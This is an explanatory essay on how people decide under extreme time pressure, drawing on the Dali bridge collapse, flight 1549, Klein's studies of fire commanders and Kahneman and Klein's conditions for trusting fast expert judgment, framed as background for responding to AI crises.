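# Human decision-making under extreme time pressure, and what it implies for AI crises

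## What quick decisions are and how two research traditions study them

People in emergencies often have to choose an action within seconds or minutes, with incomplete information. Psychologists have studied how they do it, and how well, in pilots, fire commanders, soldiers, nurses and laboratory volunteers. A harbour pilot in Baltimore made such a decision on March 26, 2024. At 1:25 a.m. the container ship *Dali*, outbound with the pilot aboard, lost electrical power and with it the steering. Eight seconds later the main engine shut down. The bow was then about 3,200 feet from the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Fifty-nine seconds after the blackout, the pilot phoned his dispatcher and, in a call of about seven seconds, said that the authorities should close the bridge.

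The *Dali* might still have missed the bridge's piers. The electrician had just restored power, the rudder worked again, and the ship was only five degrees off its heading, though its engine wasn't running. *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a second-by-second timeline of what followed. Police cars blocked traffic in both directions at 1:28:21. At 1:29:09 the bow struck a pier, and 13 seconds later the pier collapsed, followed by the main spans. Seven road workers fell into the water with the bridge, and six of them died.

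### Speed, time available and felt pressure

Emergency decisions range in scale from seconds to days. US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines in January 2009 after it hit a flock of birds over New York. According to the timeline in the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), a rumbling sound began at 15:27:18, and by 15:27:23 the captain had called for engine ignition, started the auxiliary power unit and taken over the controls. When there are only seconds, the decision has to be made by someone already in position to act. The *Dali* pilot had minutes, enough for a phone call but not for a meeting. Hours allow for tests and second opinions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections in infants before the blood tests came back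 positive. Days give a group time to argue. In October 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers had six days between learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba and announcing a naval blockade.

How fast a person decides, how much time they have, and how much pressure they feel are different quantities, but accounts of emergencies often conflate them. On the *Dali*, the pilot decided within 59 seconds, while the ship took four minutes and nine seconds to reach the pier. No instrument recorded how much pressure he felt.

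Economists distinguish how quickly people decide from how much time they have. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* calls response time endogenous when people choose how long to take, and exogenous when the experimenter imposes a limit. Someone who answers in two seconds with an hour to spare may find the question easy, so their speed tells us little about how a two-second deadline would affect them.

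How much time pressure people feel depends on how long the task takes as well as how much time they have. In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015) asked participants to rate how pressed they would feel, given the time a task needed and the time available. A model based on the relative difference between the two amounts fitted the ratings better than a simple ratio or a simple subtraction. The experiment in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* applied the same idea to doctors' literature searches, where the same time limit can be ample for one question and too short for another. Earlier work had found that answering a clinical question took 6.1 minutes on average, so the researchers set limits of three, six and nine minutes, intended to create pressure on 84, 50 and 16 per cent of questions respectively.

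Feeling short of time can worsen decisions even when the deadline stays the same. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, DeDonno and Demaree (2008) had 163 students draw 100 cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. All the students were told they had two seconds per card. Half were also told that this was usually enough time to learn the task, and the other half that it usually wasn't. Those told they had enough time drew on average 22.49 more cards from the good decks than from the bad ones, compared with 9.14 for the others. The students were playing for pretend money and the two groups' scores overlapped widely, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size on a ship's bridge. The result is still a reason to be careful about announcing in a control room that there is no time.

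### The stages of a decision and the time window

Even a decision of a few seconds involves noticing that something has changed, interpreting the change, choosing an action, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. The recording from flight 1549 lets us follow all five steps, which did not happen in a simple sequence. Fifteen seconds after the rumbling began, the captain had interpreted the problem (birds, no thrust in either engine) and chosen to turn back to LaGuardia. At 15:28:05 the controller asked whether he wanted to try for a runway there, and he replied that they were unable to and might end up in the Hudson River. Forty-one seconds later he asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. He agreed to try it, gave it up about half a minute after that, and told the controller they would be in the river.

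Meanwhile, the first officer was working through the checklist for restarting the engines. The checklist called for a speed of 300 knots, but according to the NTSB, the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the bird strike. When he reported that the engines had not relit, the captain asked for the flaps and continued with the ditching. The crew kept checking their options while deciding what to do, and changed their decisions based on what they found. The recording ends about three minutes and twenty seconds after the captain took control. All 155 people on board survived.

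The best-known model of such a sequence is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a strategist. Popular versions treat it as four steps to complete faster than the opponent. Chet Richards, who drew the diagram for Boyd, thinks this misses the point. His *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) recounts that Boyd used the phrase from his first major presentation, begun in 1977, nearly always to describe operating "inside" an adversary's loop, and defined it on paper only in the last presentation he wrote, finished in January 1996. That presentation starts from what Boyd called an implicit repertoire, the practices a person has trained until they are intuitive. The loop was his account of how people build that repertoire and revise it as circumstances change. If Richards is right, a good part of a fast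 decision is determined by training long before the emergency.

All the stages together have to fit into the time window, which runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment at which action still helps. Nuclear engineers use a similar idea. In an analysis on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, engineers simulated accidents in a pressurised water reactor to find the latest moment at which an operator could act and still satisfy the safety criteria. They then subtracted the time the action would take from the time available to get a margin.

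Each action has its own window, so one emergency can contain several. The window for keeping cars off the Key Bridge lasted from the blackout until the spans fell four minutes and 22 seconds later, and the authorities closed the bridge to traffic with 61 seconds to spare. The pilot's decision took 59 seconds. Another 45 passed before the dispatcher reached the duty officer of the Maryland Transportation Authority, 69 more before the duty officer instructed the police units at the two ends of the bridge, and 28 before their cars blocked the lanes. Most of the delay came from passing on a decision the pilot had already made.

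There was less time to warn the road crew, since they needed time to drive off the spans. The duty officer asked about the crew at about the time the lanes closed. The officer at the north end answered that he would drive out to warn them once a colleague had relieved him, but nobody reached them. The broadcaster DW reported that officials believed the workers could have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed up if someone had told them when the police got the order to stop traffic. The police got that order one minute and 29 seconds before the collapse, according to the NTSB's timeline.

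### The two traditions

Two groups of researchers seem to disagree about whether people decide well with so little time, partly because they started by studying different people doing different things.

Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work, under time pressure, with high stakes and incomplete information. It grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed that grandmasters could generally identify the most promising moves rapidly, while mediocre players often did not consider the best moves at all. William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated in 1973 that a master has 50,000 to 100,000 patterns in memory and recognises them on sight, so the master does not have to calculate every line of play. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied fire commanders and found that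 they usually acted without comparing options.

By then, others were also studying decisions in workplaces. Klein and Wright (2016), in *Macrocognition*, credit Judith Orasanu of the US Army's behavioural research institute with turning these separate projects into a field. Her programme funded several of the researchers and brought them together at regular reviews. In 1989 about 30 people met at a workshop to prepare a book and coined the field's name. The US Navy was particularly interested because its cruiser *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake a year earlier.

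The typical method is a long, structured interview about a real incident. The neonatal nurses show why the structure is needed. They could not at first say how they knew that an infant was ill, but when interviewers took them through particular cases, they described a set of cues. Some of these cues were absent from the nursing and medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital and built a training course on them. The field has since spread well beyond emergencies. Gore, Shortland and colleagues (2023), in *Naturalistic decision making (NDM)*, list intelligence work, weather forecasting, trading and sport among the field's subjects.

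The heuristics and biases research tradition documents systematic errors in intuitive judgment, mostly through experiments. It descends from a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The studies covered outcomes such as academic success and whether a patient would become violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

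One reason is that people are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated that clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician. Its only advantage was that it always gave the same answer for the same facts.

Daniel Kahneman read Meehl in 1955, while he was assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments predicted almost nothing, yet after each new interview he felt as sure as before that he understood the candidate. He later studied the causes of such confident errors with Amos Tversky. Their first experiment, in 1969, asked experts in statistics, including two who had written textbooks, what sample sizes they would choose for a study. The experts relied on intuition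 and chose wrongly, even though they knew the relevant rules well. Tversky and Kahneman traced such errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work well but sometimes fail badly.

Psychologists often call the mind's automatic, almost effortless operations System 1. A firefighter's sudden sense that a house is dangerous is one example. System 2 covers deliberate, effortful operations, such as multiplying 17 by 24 or checking whether a first impression was right. Both traditions use this distinction, but naturalistic researchers mostly study System 1 responses that come from long experience, while researchers in Kahneman's tradition mostly study those that people produce without it.

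The two traditions also judge the same performance by different standards. In naturalistic research, the standard is the performance of the best practitioners, who are usually identified by their colleagues. If firefighters say that a fire would not have spread so far under captain X as it did under captain Y, then X counts as an expert. In the other tradition, the standard is the best possible use of the available information, whether or not any human has ever achieved it. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe this as a comparison with an ideal observer, which marks the upper limit of what a person could do. This standard is much harder to meet. Kahneman and Klein point out that an experienced clinician can be better than any novice and still worse than a formula. A favourable finding from one tradition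 and an unfavourable one from the other may therefore both be true of the same person.

Neither standard is easy to apply to an emergency. Colleagues can misjudge who is skilled, particularly when outcomes depend heavily on luck, and Klein and Wright admit that their field examines tasks with no correct solution, which makes performance hard to evaluate. Comparing a decision with an ideal observer's requires a known right answer and a defined set of facts. Laboratory researchers get both by giving students unfamiliar tasks, but this leaves out the ten or twenty years of experience that a fire commander brings. Kahneman and Klein, one from each tradition, compared their evidence over several years and found that they agreed on when to trust a fast expert judgment.

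An AI crisis is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse threatens serious harm and people must respond while it unfolds. The system may act much faster than they can. In Baltimore, a one-sentence instruction took two minutes and 22 seconds to get from the pilot, through a dispatcher and a duty officer, to the cars that blocked the road, even though everyone involved was awake and on duty. Software can take many actions in that time, and convening the people who would normally decide takes far longer. It therefore matters which judgments people can still make well before they can meet.

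## How experienced commanders choose an action without comparing options

In 1985, Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire officers about difficult incidents and found that the officers had usually considered only one option. Textbooks describe a decision maker who lists the options, scores each on everything that matters and takes the one with the highest total. Klein and his colleagues had doubted that anyone had time for this at a fire, but they had still expected officers to compare two options, a hypothesis they thought radical. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) explained the finding with a model of the recognition-primed decision, in which a person recognises a situation as familiar and takes the action that comes with it, after a mental check if time allows.

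### The model step by step

An officer arriving at a fire first looks at the colour and amount of the smoke, the age and materials of the building, the wind, and any sign that people are inside. The officer recognises the type of fire from these cues and from knowing how fires behave. Experienced officers have been to hundreds of house fires, and their separate memories have merged into a prototype, a general picture of how houses are laid out, how fire spreads through them and how crews fight it.

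Recognizing a situation as a familiar type gives a commander a goal, some expectations, a few cues to watch and a typical action. At a fire in a plastics factory, for example, smoke was coming from the front of the building, and the officer took it for a simple fire. His goal was to get water onto the place where the fire was burning, and the typical action was to aim the hoses at the source of the smoke. If he had read the fire correctly, the smoke should have turned whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. It didn't, and he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Because he knew what to expect and when, he found out within about a minute that his first reading was wrong.

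An officer with a little time can use mental simulation, which means imagining an action step by step to see whether it would work before ordering it. The head of a rescue squad did this at a car crash where the driver was unconscious and the doors would not open. Firefighters were shouting for him to fetch the hydraulic tool for prying metal apart, which was the standard procedure. He had noticed that the roof supports had snapped, and he thought the crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds picturing how they would move the driver, at what angle, and where they would support the driver's back. He ran through the scene at least twice, and it worked each time. He gave the order, and the rescue succeeded.

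When an officer imagines an action and sees it fail, he modifies it or drops it and imagines the next one. One commander went through four ideas this way in less than a minute, without comparing any of them with each other. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a road sign below a highway overpass, and two of his crew had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. The standard equipment was a harness that fastens from the front, but she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger both her and the crew. Fastening the harness from behind would have strained her back. The next standard item, a strap, also fastened from the front, and he could find no other way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to their ladders. It fastens easily from behind and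 has a single buckle, so he sent for it.

The belt turned out to be a poor choice. Ladder belts are made to fit sturdy firefighters in protective coats, so the woman slipped through hers and fell. Luckily, a second crew had raised a ladder below and caught her. The commander realized only afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would have secured her better.

Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on the first option that is good enough. He did not explain how people could find a workable option without generating many first. Klein's group thought that experience makes a workable action the first, or one of the first, to come to mind. An officer who considers actions one at a time always has something to do if time runs out, whereas someone halfway through a comparison has not yet chosen anything. The drawback is that the officer may act before thinking of a better option,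 like the rope.

The current model has three variants, which differ in what the officer is unsure about. In a simple match, he has no doubts and acts at once. An officer walking around a burning factory saw fire coming through a wall and immediately ordered his crew to turn their hoses on it, without finishing his inspection. If the officer recognises the situation but is unsure about the action, as at the car crash, he evaluates the action by mental simulation. Klein added the third variant, diagnosis, about ten years after the interviews. In this variant, the officer does not yet understand the situation and has to find an explanation for it before he can think of an action.

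One of the original incidents shows how diagnosis works. An officer called to an apartment building found flames in the basement, climbing a laundry chute. He judged that he could contain the fire and sent a hose to the second floor to hit it from above. Later he learned that the fire had passed the third floor, and he saw smoke coming from under the roof at the front of the building. To explain the smoke, he pictured the fire going up the chute to the fourth floor, hitting the ceiling and spreading along the hall. This explanation changed his goal from putting the fire out to getting people out. He called for more crews and assigned some of them to keep the front stairs clear, which had hardly mattered before.

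### How the interviews worked and what they found

The officers rarely felt that they had made decisions, so asking them directly how they decided would have produced little. The researchers instead adapted critical-incident interviewing, which the psychologist John Flanagan had described in 1954. They asked each officer for an incident that had challenged him, let him tell it from beginning to end, and then went back over it with him to build a timeline. For each decision, they asked what he had known and wanted, what else he had considered, how long he had taken, and how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. An interview lasted about two hours, and coding an incident took another three to seven.

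Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe the critical decision method, a fuller technique that grew from this work and is meant to recover knowledge that manuals leave out. They argue that expertise often shows only on rare problems for which textbook knowledge is not enough, which is a good reason to ask about unusual incidents. They also warn that rank and years of service do not always go with skill. That warning applies to the fire study, whose participants had high rank and long service.

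There were 26 of them, from seven fire departments: 16 chiefs, four captains and six lieutenants. They had served 23 years on average, and none had served fewer than 12. Between them they described 32 incidents, of which 29 were fires, two were rescues and one was a gas leak. (The researchers counted one enormous fire, at an oil pumping station, as three incidents.)

The researchers identified 156 decision points in these incidents, moments when the officer could have done something else. The officers usually could not name an alternative. The interviewers then asked what a novice might have been foolish enough to try, and sometimes had to suggest options themselves. The table shows how Klein and colleagues classified the decision points.

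| How the officer chose | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total | Took less than a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to a familiar type | 10 | 117 | 127 | 114 |
| Deliberated between options | 8 | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 | 122 |

Matches account for 81 per cent of the decision points, and about 78 per cent of all decisions took less than a minute. The researchers had expected officers to reason from particular past fires, but a single memory prompted the action in only three cases, all counted as matches in the table. In one, an officer at a burning apartment building noticed a billboard near the roof, remembered another billboard that had fallen during a fire, and had the crowd moved back.

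Even when officers deliberated, they typically compared two known options on a single point, such as safety or speed, which is not the method textbooks describe. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose a hand ladder over the remaining side rails because it was safer. Another was worried that a gas leak would start fires in nearby houses. When he came to an empty house, he could either break in or look for the owners or a key. He did not break in, because he was sensitive about the public's image of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons".

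Such a comparison can be quick. Half of the ten deliberated decisions outside the pumping station took less than a minute. But none of the 18 deliberated decisions occurred when someone's life was under immediate threat. The researchers put 39 decision points in that category, and in 37 the officer acted on a match. *Decision-making*, the National Fire Chiefs Council's guidance for UK control-room staff, similarly notes that the first decisions about what to send to an incident have to be rapid and often rest on limited information, while staff can take longer over relief crews and cover for other areas.

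### Two fires that did not match

A captain fighting a house fire led his crew to what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back of the house, and directed water onto it. The water did not have the effect he expected, and he noticed that the room was unusually hot and quiet. He had a strong sense that something was wrong but no idea what it was, and he ordered everyone out. The fire was in the basement, directly below them, which explained why the water did so little and how the room could be both hot and quiet.

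The captain credited a sixth sense. The researchers' explanation is that he had learned from many fires how heat, noise and water normally go together, and that he reacted when they did not match. If they are right, experience can warn people that something is wrong even when they cannot explain what it is. The captain did not need to know the cause before leaving the house, because leaving was a holding action, a reversible step that limits harm while people find out more.

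We should not put too much weight on one story. The captain described the fire ten years after it happened, and the report contains two versions of the ending. In one, the floor collapsed within a minute of the crew's leaving. In the other, the captain was still inside, at a window asking about a colleague reported missing, when the floor of the next room gave way and he jumped out. Officers also have more reason to remember leaving a house just before the floor fell in than leaving one that stayed up, so we can't tell how often such a feeling is a false alarm.

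The officers at the pumping station could not match their fire to a familiar type. On Christmas Eve, with a wind chill of minus 40 degrees, one of the station's oil tanks ruptured and the oil caught fire, producing a wall of flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns. They had little foam and no water supply on the site, and nobody was clearly in command. Most of the firefighters wore masks against the cold, which made it hard to tell who was who. They worried most about a tank that was still full and had begun to burn around the rim.

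They first sprayed foam at the rim from a truck on the road, but the truck was too far away and the wind broke up the foam. Next they had steel pipes made to hook over the side of the tank, but the heat burned the foam off. Foams from different suppliers were incompatible. Specialists from an oil company arrived, boasted of their courage, and failed as well. One commander said of the days before the right help came, "our heads were like stone." Finally, two men from another firm arrived at four in the morning, looked the site over, and knew at once what to do and where to get the equipment. The fire took a week to contain.

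Only 10 of the 22 decisions at this fire were matches, or 45 per cent, compared with 87 per cent elsewhere. The difference has several possible causes, and we can't separate them using one fire. One is unfamiliarity, and the speed of the last two specialists supports this explanation. Another is that officers at the pumping station made most of their decisions in group discussions, and groups have to talk about options to agree. The officers also had more time. The researchers rated the time pressure as low or moderate at 19 of the 22 decision points there, compared with 42 of 134 elsewhere.

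The chiefs had years of experience with other fires, but very little of it helped. People who face an unfamiliar kind of AI crisis may be in the same position, and the chiefs' case suggests looking early for someone who has dealt with a similar one.

### What the interviews can't tell us

The evidence consists of officers' memories, and 11 of the 32 incidents were more than three years old at the time of the interview. Even fresh memories can be unreliable, because people are often wrong about what influenced them, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had pointed out in 1977. Klein and colleagues tried to get around this by asking officers what they had seen, heard and thought at a given moment, and not just why they had acted. They also pressed for signs of deliberation before they accepted any other description. The officers kept insisting that they had not compared options,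 so they were probably not saying what the interviewers wanted to hear. Still, an officer could have dismissed an alternative too quickly to notice or remember it, and the researchers would have counted that decision as a match.

The figures for time are rough. Officers often answered "immediately", which the researchers coded as less than a minute. Officers also found time pressure hard to rate, so the researchers mostly inferred it from the timeline. The estimates cover only the choice of an action, not the time an officer spent working out what was going on, which the researchers came to see as often the most important part of the decision. Emergency planners therefore can't conclude from the table that experienced people need less than a minute from the first sign of trouble to decide what to do.

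The researchers also did not formally test whether two coders would classify the same decision the same way. Instead, colleagues read and criticised each other's work. The report gives inconsistent totals, listing 18 deliberated decisions in its results but mentioning 16 in its discussion.

The study examined how officers chose but did not measure whether their decisions were right. This is its most serious gap for anyone who wants to know how far to trust such decisions. The researchers noticed some errors of judgment, and officers picked five of the incidents partly because the outcome had disappointed them, but nobody scored the 156 decisions. The 81 per cent figure therefore shows only how often officers relied on recognition. The researchers offered their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

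### Is the first option a good one?

The model's central claim, according to Gary Klein's website summary, *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experience can make the first option that comes to mind a plausible one. Testing this requires a task in which someone can grade the options, including those the person considered but did not choose. Nobody can rerun a fire, so researchers have mostly used sport and chess.

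In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) studied handball players and proposed that people in a familiar situation think of options roughly in order of quality, stop after two or three, and choose the first. Players who generated fewer options made better and more consistent decisions. In *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, Raab and Johnson (2007) followed handball players of different skill levels for two years and added eye tracking to connect how they searched a scene with the options they produced.

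Children show the same pattern. In *A developmental perspective on option generation and selection*, Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues gave a soccer task to 73 children aged 6 to 13 on four occasions. The children produced only a few options, and the better ones came first. *Do the best players "take-the-first"?* found that time pressure led 169 young soccer players to generate fewer but better options.

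A skilled player may think of fewer options because the first is already good. If so, forcing a weaker player to stop early would gain nothing, so it doesn't follow that players should think less. *When to blink and when to think* found that, among 54 handball players, those who preferred to decide by intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also more intuitive, so here too skill may explain both the preference and the results.

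Researchers can measure skill more precisely in chess, because players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from their results against each other. Grandmasters and computer programs can also grade every move. Klein and colleagues studied his question in chess in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995). In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) tested 34 players, including grandmasters. The players named about three moves per position, often kept the first as their final choice, and named worse moves as they went on.

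In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers repeated the experiment with 92 weaker players from the German Chess Association. They showed each player four positions. The player had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and four minutes to work out the consequences and choose the best.

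This time the first move had no clear advantage. Later moves were rated slightly lower, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The players kept their first move as the final choice in only 37 per cent of cases. Stronger players listed more moves than weaker ones, particularly in positions that called for a short-term, tactical move, although the researchers had predicted they would list fewer. This is evidence against the rule from handball, at least below the top level, and it suggests that a short list is not in itself a sign of skill.

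Raab and colleagues conclude that taking the first option becomes reliably effective only at higher levels of expertise. They can't say where the threshold lies, because they tested four positions and had no grandmasters in the new sample. Their result weakens the recognition-primed model less than it weakens the handball rule, because Klein claims only that an experienced person's first option is workable, not that it is better than the second or third. But it does matter whether someone is an expert or merely experienced. Members of a national chess association have usually played for years, and on average their moves were still worse than those of the stronger players in the earlier study. Chess players can be separated into these groups by rating, but fire officers have no such rating, so the 1985 researchers had to rely on rank and length of service.

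### Commanders on film and in simulated emergencies

Filming people at work removes much of the reliance on memory. In 2015, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey used helmet cameras to film UK fire service incident commanders at real incidents. Official guidance taught commanders to assess the situation, form a plan and then carry it out, but on film they mostly went from assessment straight to action, which fits the idea of a simple match. They also showed little sign of thinking through an action's consequences beforehand, so the film supports recognition better than it supports mental simulation. But a camera can't record silent thought, and a simulation that takes a few seconds, like the one at the car crash, would be easy to miss.

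Commanders who act on what a situation reminds them of may not recognise when the usual response is inappropriate. UK fire services have standard operating procedures for routine emergencies, but they allow a commander to depart from them in certain conditions, for instance to save a life or to stop an incident from getting worse. This is officially called operational discretion. In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) tested whether commanders use it when they should. They put 43 commanders, with an average of almost 23 years' service, through two simulated incidents of about half an hour each, with moving images of the scene and actors playing police, ambulance officers and relatives.

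In one simulation, five young children had fallen down a deep sinkhole in a remote place. The standard procedure was to wait for specialist rope teams, but the danger to life justified departing from it, such as by lowering a firefighter on equipment that could not bring him back up. The other simulation was a contained fire in a high-rise flat, with no immediate danger to people or property. The standard procedure called for two crews with hoses, one to fight the fire and one to protect the first crew's escape route, and nothing justified doing less.

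The commanders did roughly the opposite of what the guidance intends. Ten of the 43 used discretion at the sinkhole, where it was allowed, and 23 used it in the flat, where it was not. Fifteen followed procedure in both cases and five departed from it in both. One researcher scored all the videos twice, and a second checked a sample and agreed with him on every video in it. This is a better safeguard than the 1985 study had.

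Butler and colleagues suspect that stress is the explanation. The sinkhole incident was more stressful than the other one, according to a blood test and partly according to the commanders' own ratings, and laboratory studies suggest that people under stress fall back on rules. Stress would explain why commanders were reluctant to depart from procedure at the sinkhole, but not why over half of them departed from a familiar procedure without justification in the calmer incident.

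The recognition-primed model suggests another explanation, which the experiment did not test. A fire in a flat is a very familiar emergency. A commander may have recognised it as minor, pictured one crew putting it out, and sent that crew in without the second. Experience with such fires may therefore have made commanders more willing to depart from procedure. A sinkhole with children in it probably matched nothing in most commanders' experience, so they had little to draw on for improvising, and the procedure was the only course of action they had ready.

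Only five of the 43 commanders both used discretion at the sinkhole and kept to the procedure in the flat. The two simulations differed in many ways besides familiarity and stress, and a careful commander might have good reasons not to risk lowering a firefighter who can't be raised again. Still, the result suggests that when emergency rules include an exception for unprecedented events, experienced people may not know when to use it.

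## When a fast expert judgment can be trusted

Long experience is a weak reason to trust someone's quick judgment, because it did not guarantee good decisions among the chess players or the fire commanders. Building on work by the psychologists James Shanteau and Robin Hogarth, Kahneman and Klein proposed a better test. They ask whether the setting contains learnable cues and whether the person has had a proper chance to learn them.

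### Recognition and its two conditions

Both authors accept Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. Simon wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired, or a small child who can tell a dog from a cat. The child can't list the differences between dogs and cats, but there must be differences, and the child must have met enough of both animals to learn them.

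Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting a fast expert judgment. The expert must be working in a high-validity environment, meaning one where observable cues reliably indicate what will happen next or which action will work. The expert must also have long practice in that environment, with quick, clear feedback.

Practice doesn't improve judgment when there are no valid cues to learn. A burning building very probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, but a share that is about to rise gives no public sign, because buyers who saw one would already have pushed the price up. A trader can pick shares for thirty years, see the results every day, and still learn nothing about which to pick. Long-term political forecasting seems similar. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 15 years studying forecasts by highly educated specialists and found them no more accurate than those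 of untrained newspaper readers.

Valid cues don't help someone who has had no chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding around the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. The building's behavior still follows the laws of physics, so a firefighter who had seen many such fires might know when to get out, but no firefighter has that experience.

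The two conditions also depend on each other. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Where luck decides most outcomes, good decisions often end badly and bad ones well, so people learn little from results. Those who happen to do well may conclude that they are skilled.

The amount of practice people need varies widely between skills. By one estimate, chess masters need 10,000 hours, while a child learns to recognise dogs from far fewer than a thousand examples.

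A setting can have high validity and still be uncertain. A poker player who makes the best possible bet may lose the hand, but skilled players find favourable bets more often and so make money over many hands. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class. That is harder to accept, because a general has far fewer battles to learn from than a poker player has hands. Still, poker shows why one outcome, good or bad, is not enough to judge anyone's intuition.

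### Learning the wrong lesson

In some settings people get plenty of practice and clear feedback, but the feedback misleads them. Hogarth called these environments "wicked". His best example is an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient on the ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. Many of them then developed typhoid because he had infected them, and he took each new case as evidence that his hunches were right.

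The physician went wrong because his own action produced the outcome he was predicting. People who handle emergencies face the opposite problem, because their actions may prevent the outcome they predict. An operator who shuts a machine down at the first odd reading rarely finds out whether it would have failed, and so could trust a worthless cue for years.

### Experts in some tasks and not in others

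Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts who work with static things, such as physicists. The table shows how he sorted the professions, as Kahneman and Klein report it.

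| Evidence on performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

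Good performance went with predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback, among other features, which agrees with Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Shanteau also said that experts do better when the thing they are judging does not change as they look at it. Emergencies do change, which is a reason to be less trusting of quick judgments in them, although Shanteau lists test pilots among the experts who perform well.

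Kahneman and Klein suspect that nearly every profession belongs in the bottom row, with expertise in some tasks and not in others. They call this fractionated expertise. An auditor may be expert at checking hard figures, such as the money customers owe, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Physicians have expertise in some diagnoses and not in others. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. The difference often depends on feedback. Financial analysts and psychotherapists soon learn how their short-term predictions turned out, but news of long-term failures comes late and is hard to interpret.

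Both professionals and observers have trouble seeing where a professional's expertise ends. An analyst who really can tell whether a company will do well may feel just as able to tell whether its shares are cheap, which is a different and probably hopeless task. Someone choosing whom to rely on in an emergency would have to assess each kind of judgment separately rather than go by job title.

### Confidence, and the sense that something is wrong

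Kahneman and Klein say that people don't feel less sure when they are guessing, because intuitions from skill and from mental shortcuts both come to mind as a single answer. A well-known puzzle shows how easily people accept a wrong one. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is five cents, and checking takes only a moment, but about half the students at universities such as MIT and Princeton got it wrong, as did about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones.

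People's confidence in a judgment depends largely on how well their pieces of information agree, whatever the quality of that information. If three alarms take their readings from one faulty sensor, they will all agree, and the operator will feel surer than after a single alarm while knowing nothing more. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Strategic decisions*, Kahneman said that people who can build a simple and coherent story feel confident however poorly it is grounded. He and Klein also agreed that senior executives are good at making others confident in their judgment, even without a strong basis for it. A commander's certainty is therefore poor evidence to the rest of the team that the commander is right.

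Kahneman and Klein do credit experts with a related ability, noticing that a situation is abnormal. The captain who left the hot, quiet house did this, and so do physicians who realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease and begin a deliberate search. Experts can notice this because they know what normal cases look like. To tell whether their own intuition is sound, they would need similar knowledge of their own thinking, which people don't seem to have. It is therefore reasonable to give more weight to an experienced person's sense that something is wrong than to their certainty that they are right.

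Klein's impression from his fieldwork is that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to judge matters outside their field, perhaps because they work with standard methods and clear feedback and suffer directly from their errors. This impression is not based on measurements.

### Formulas against clinicians

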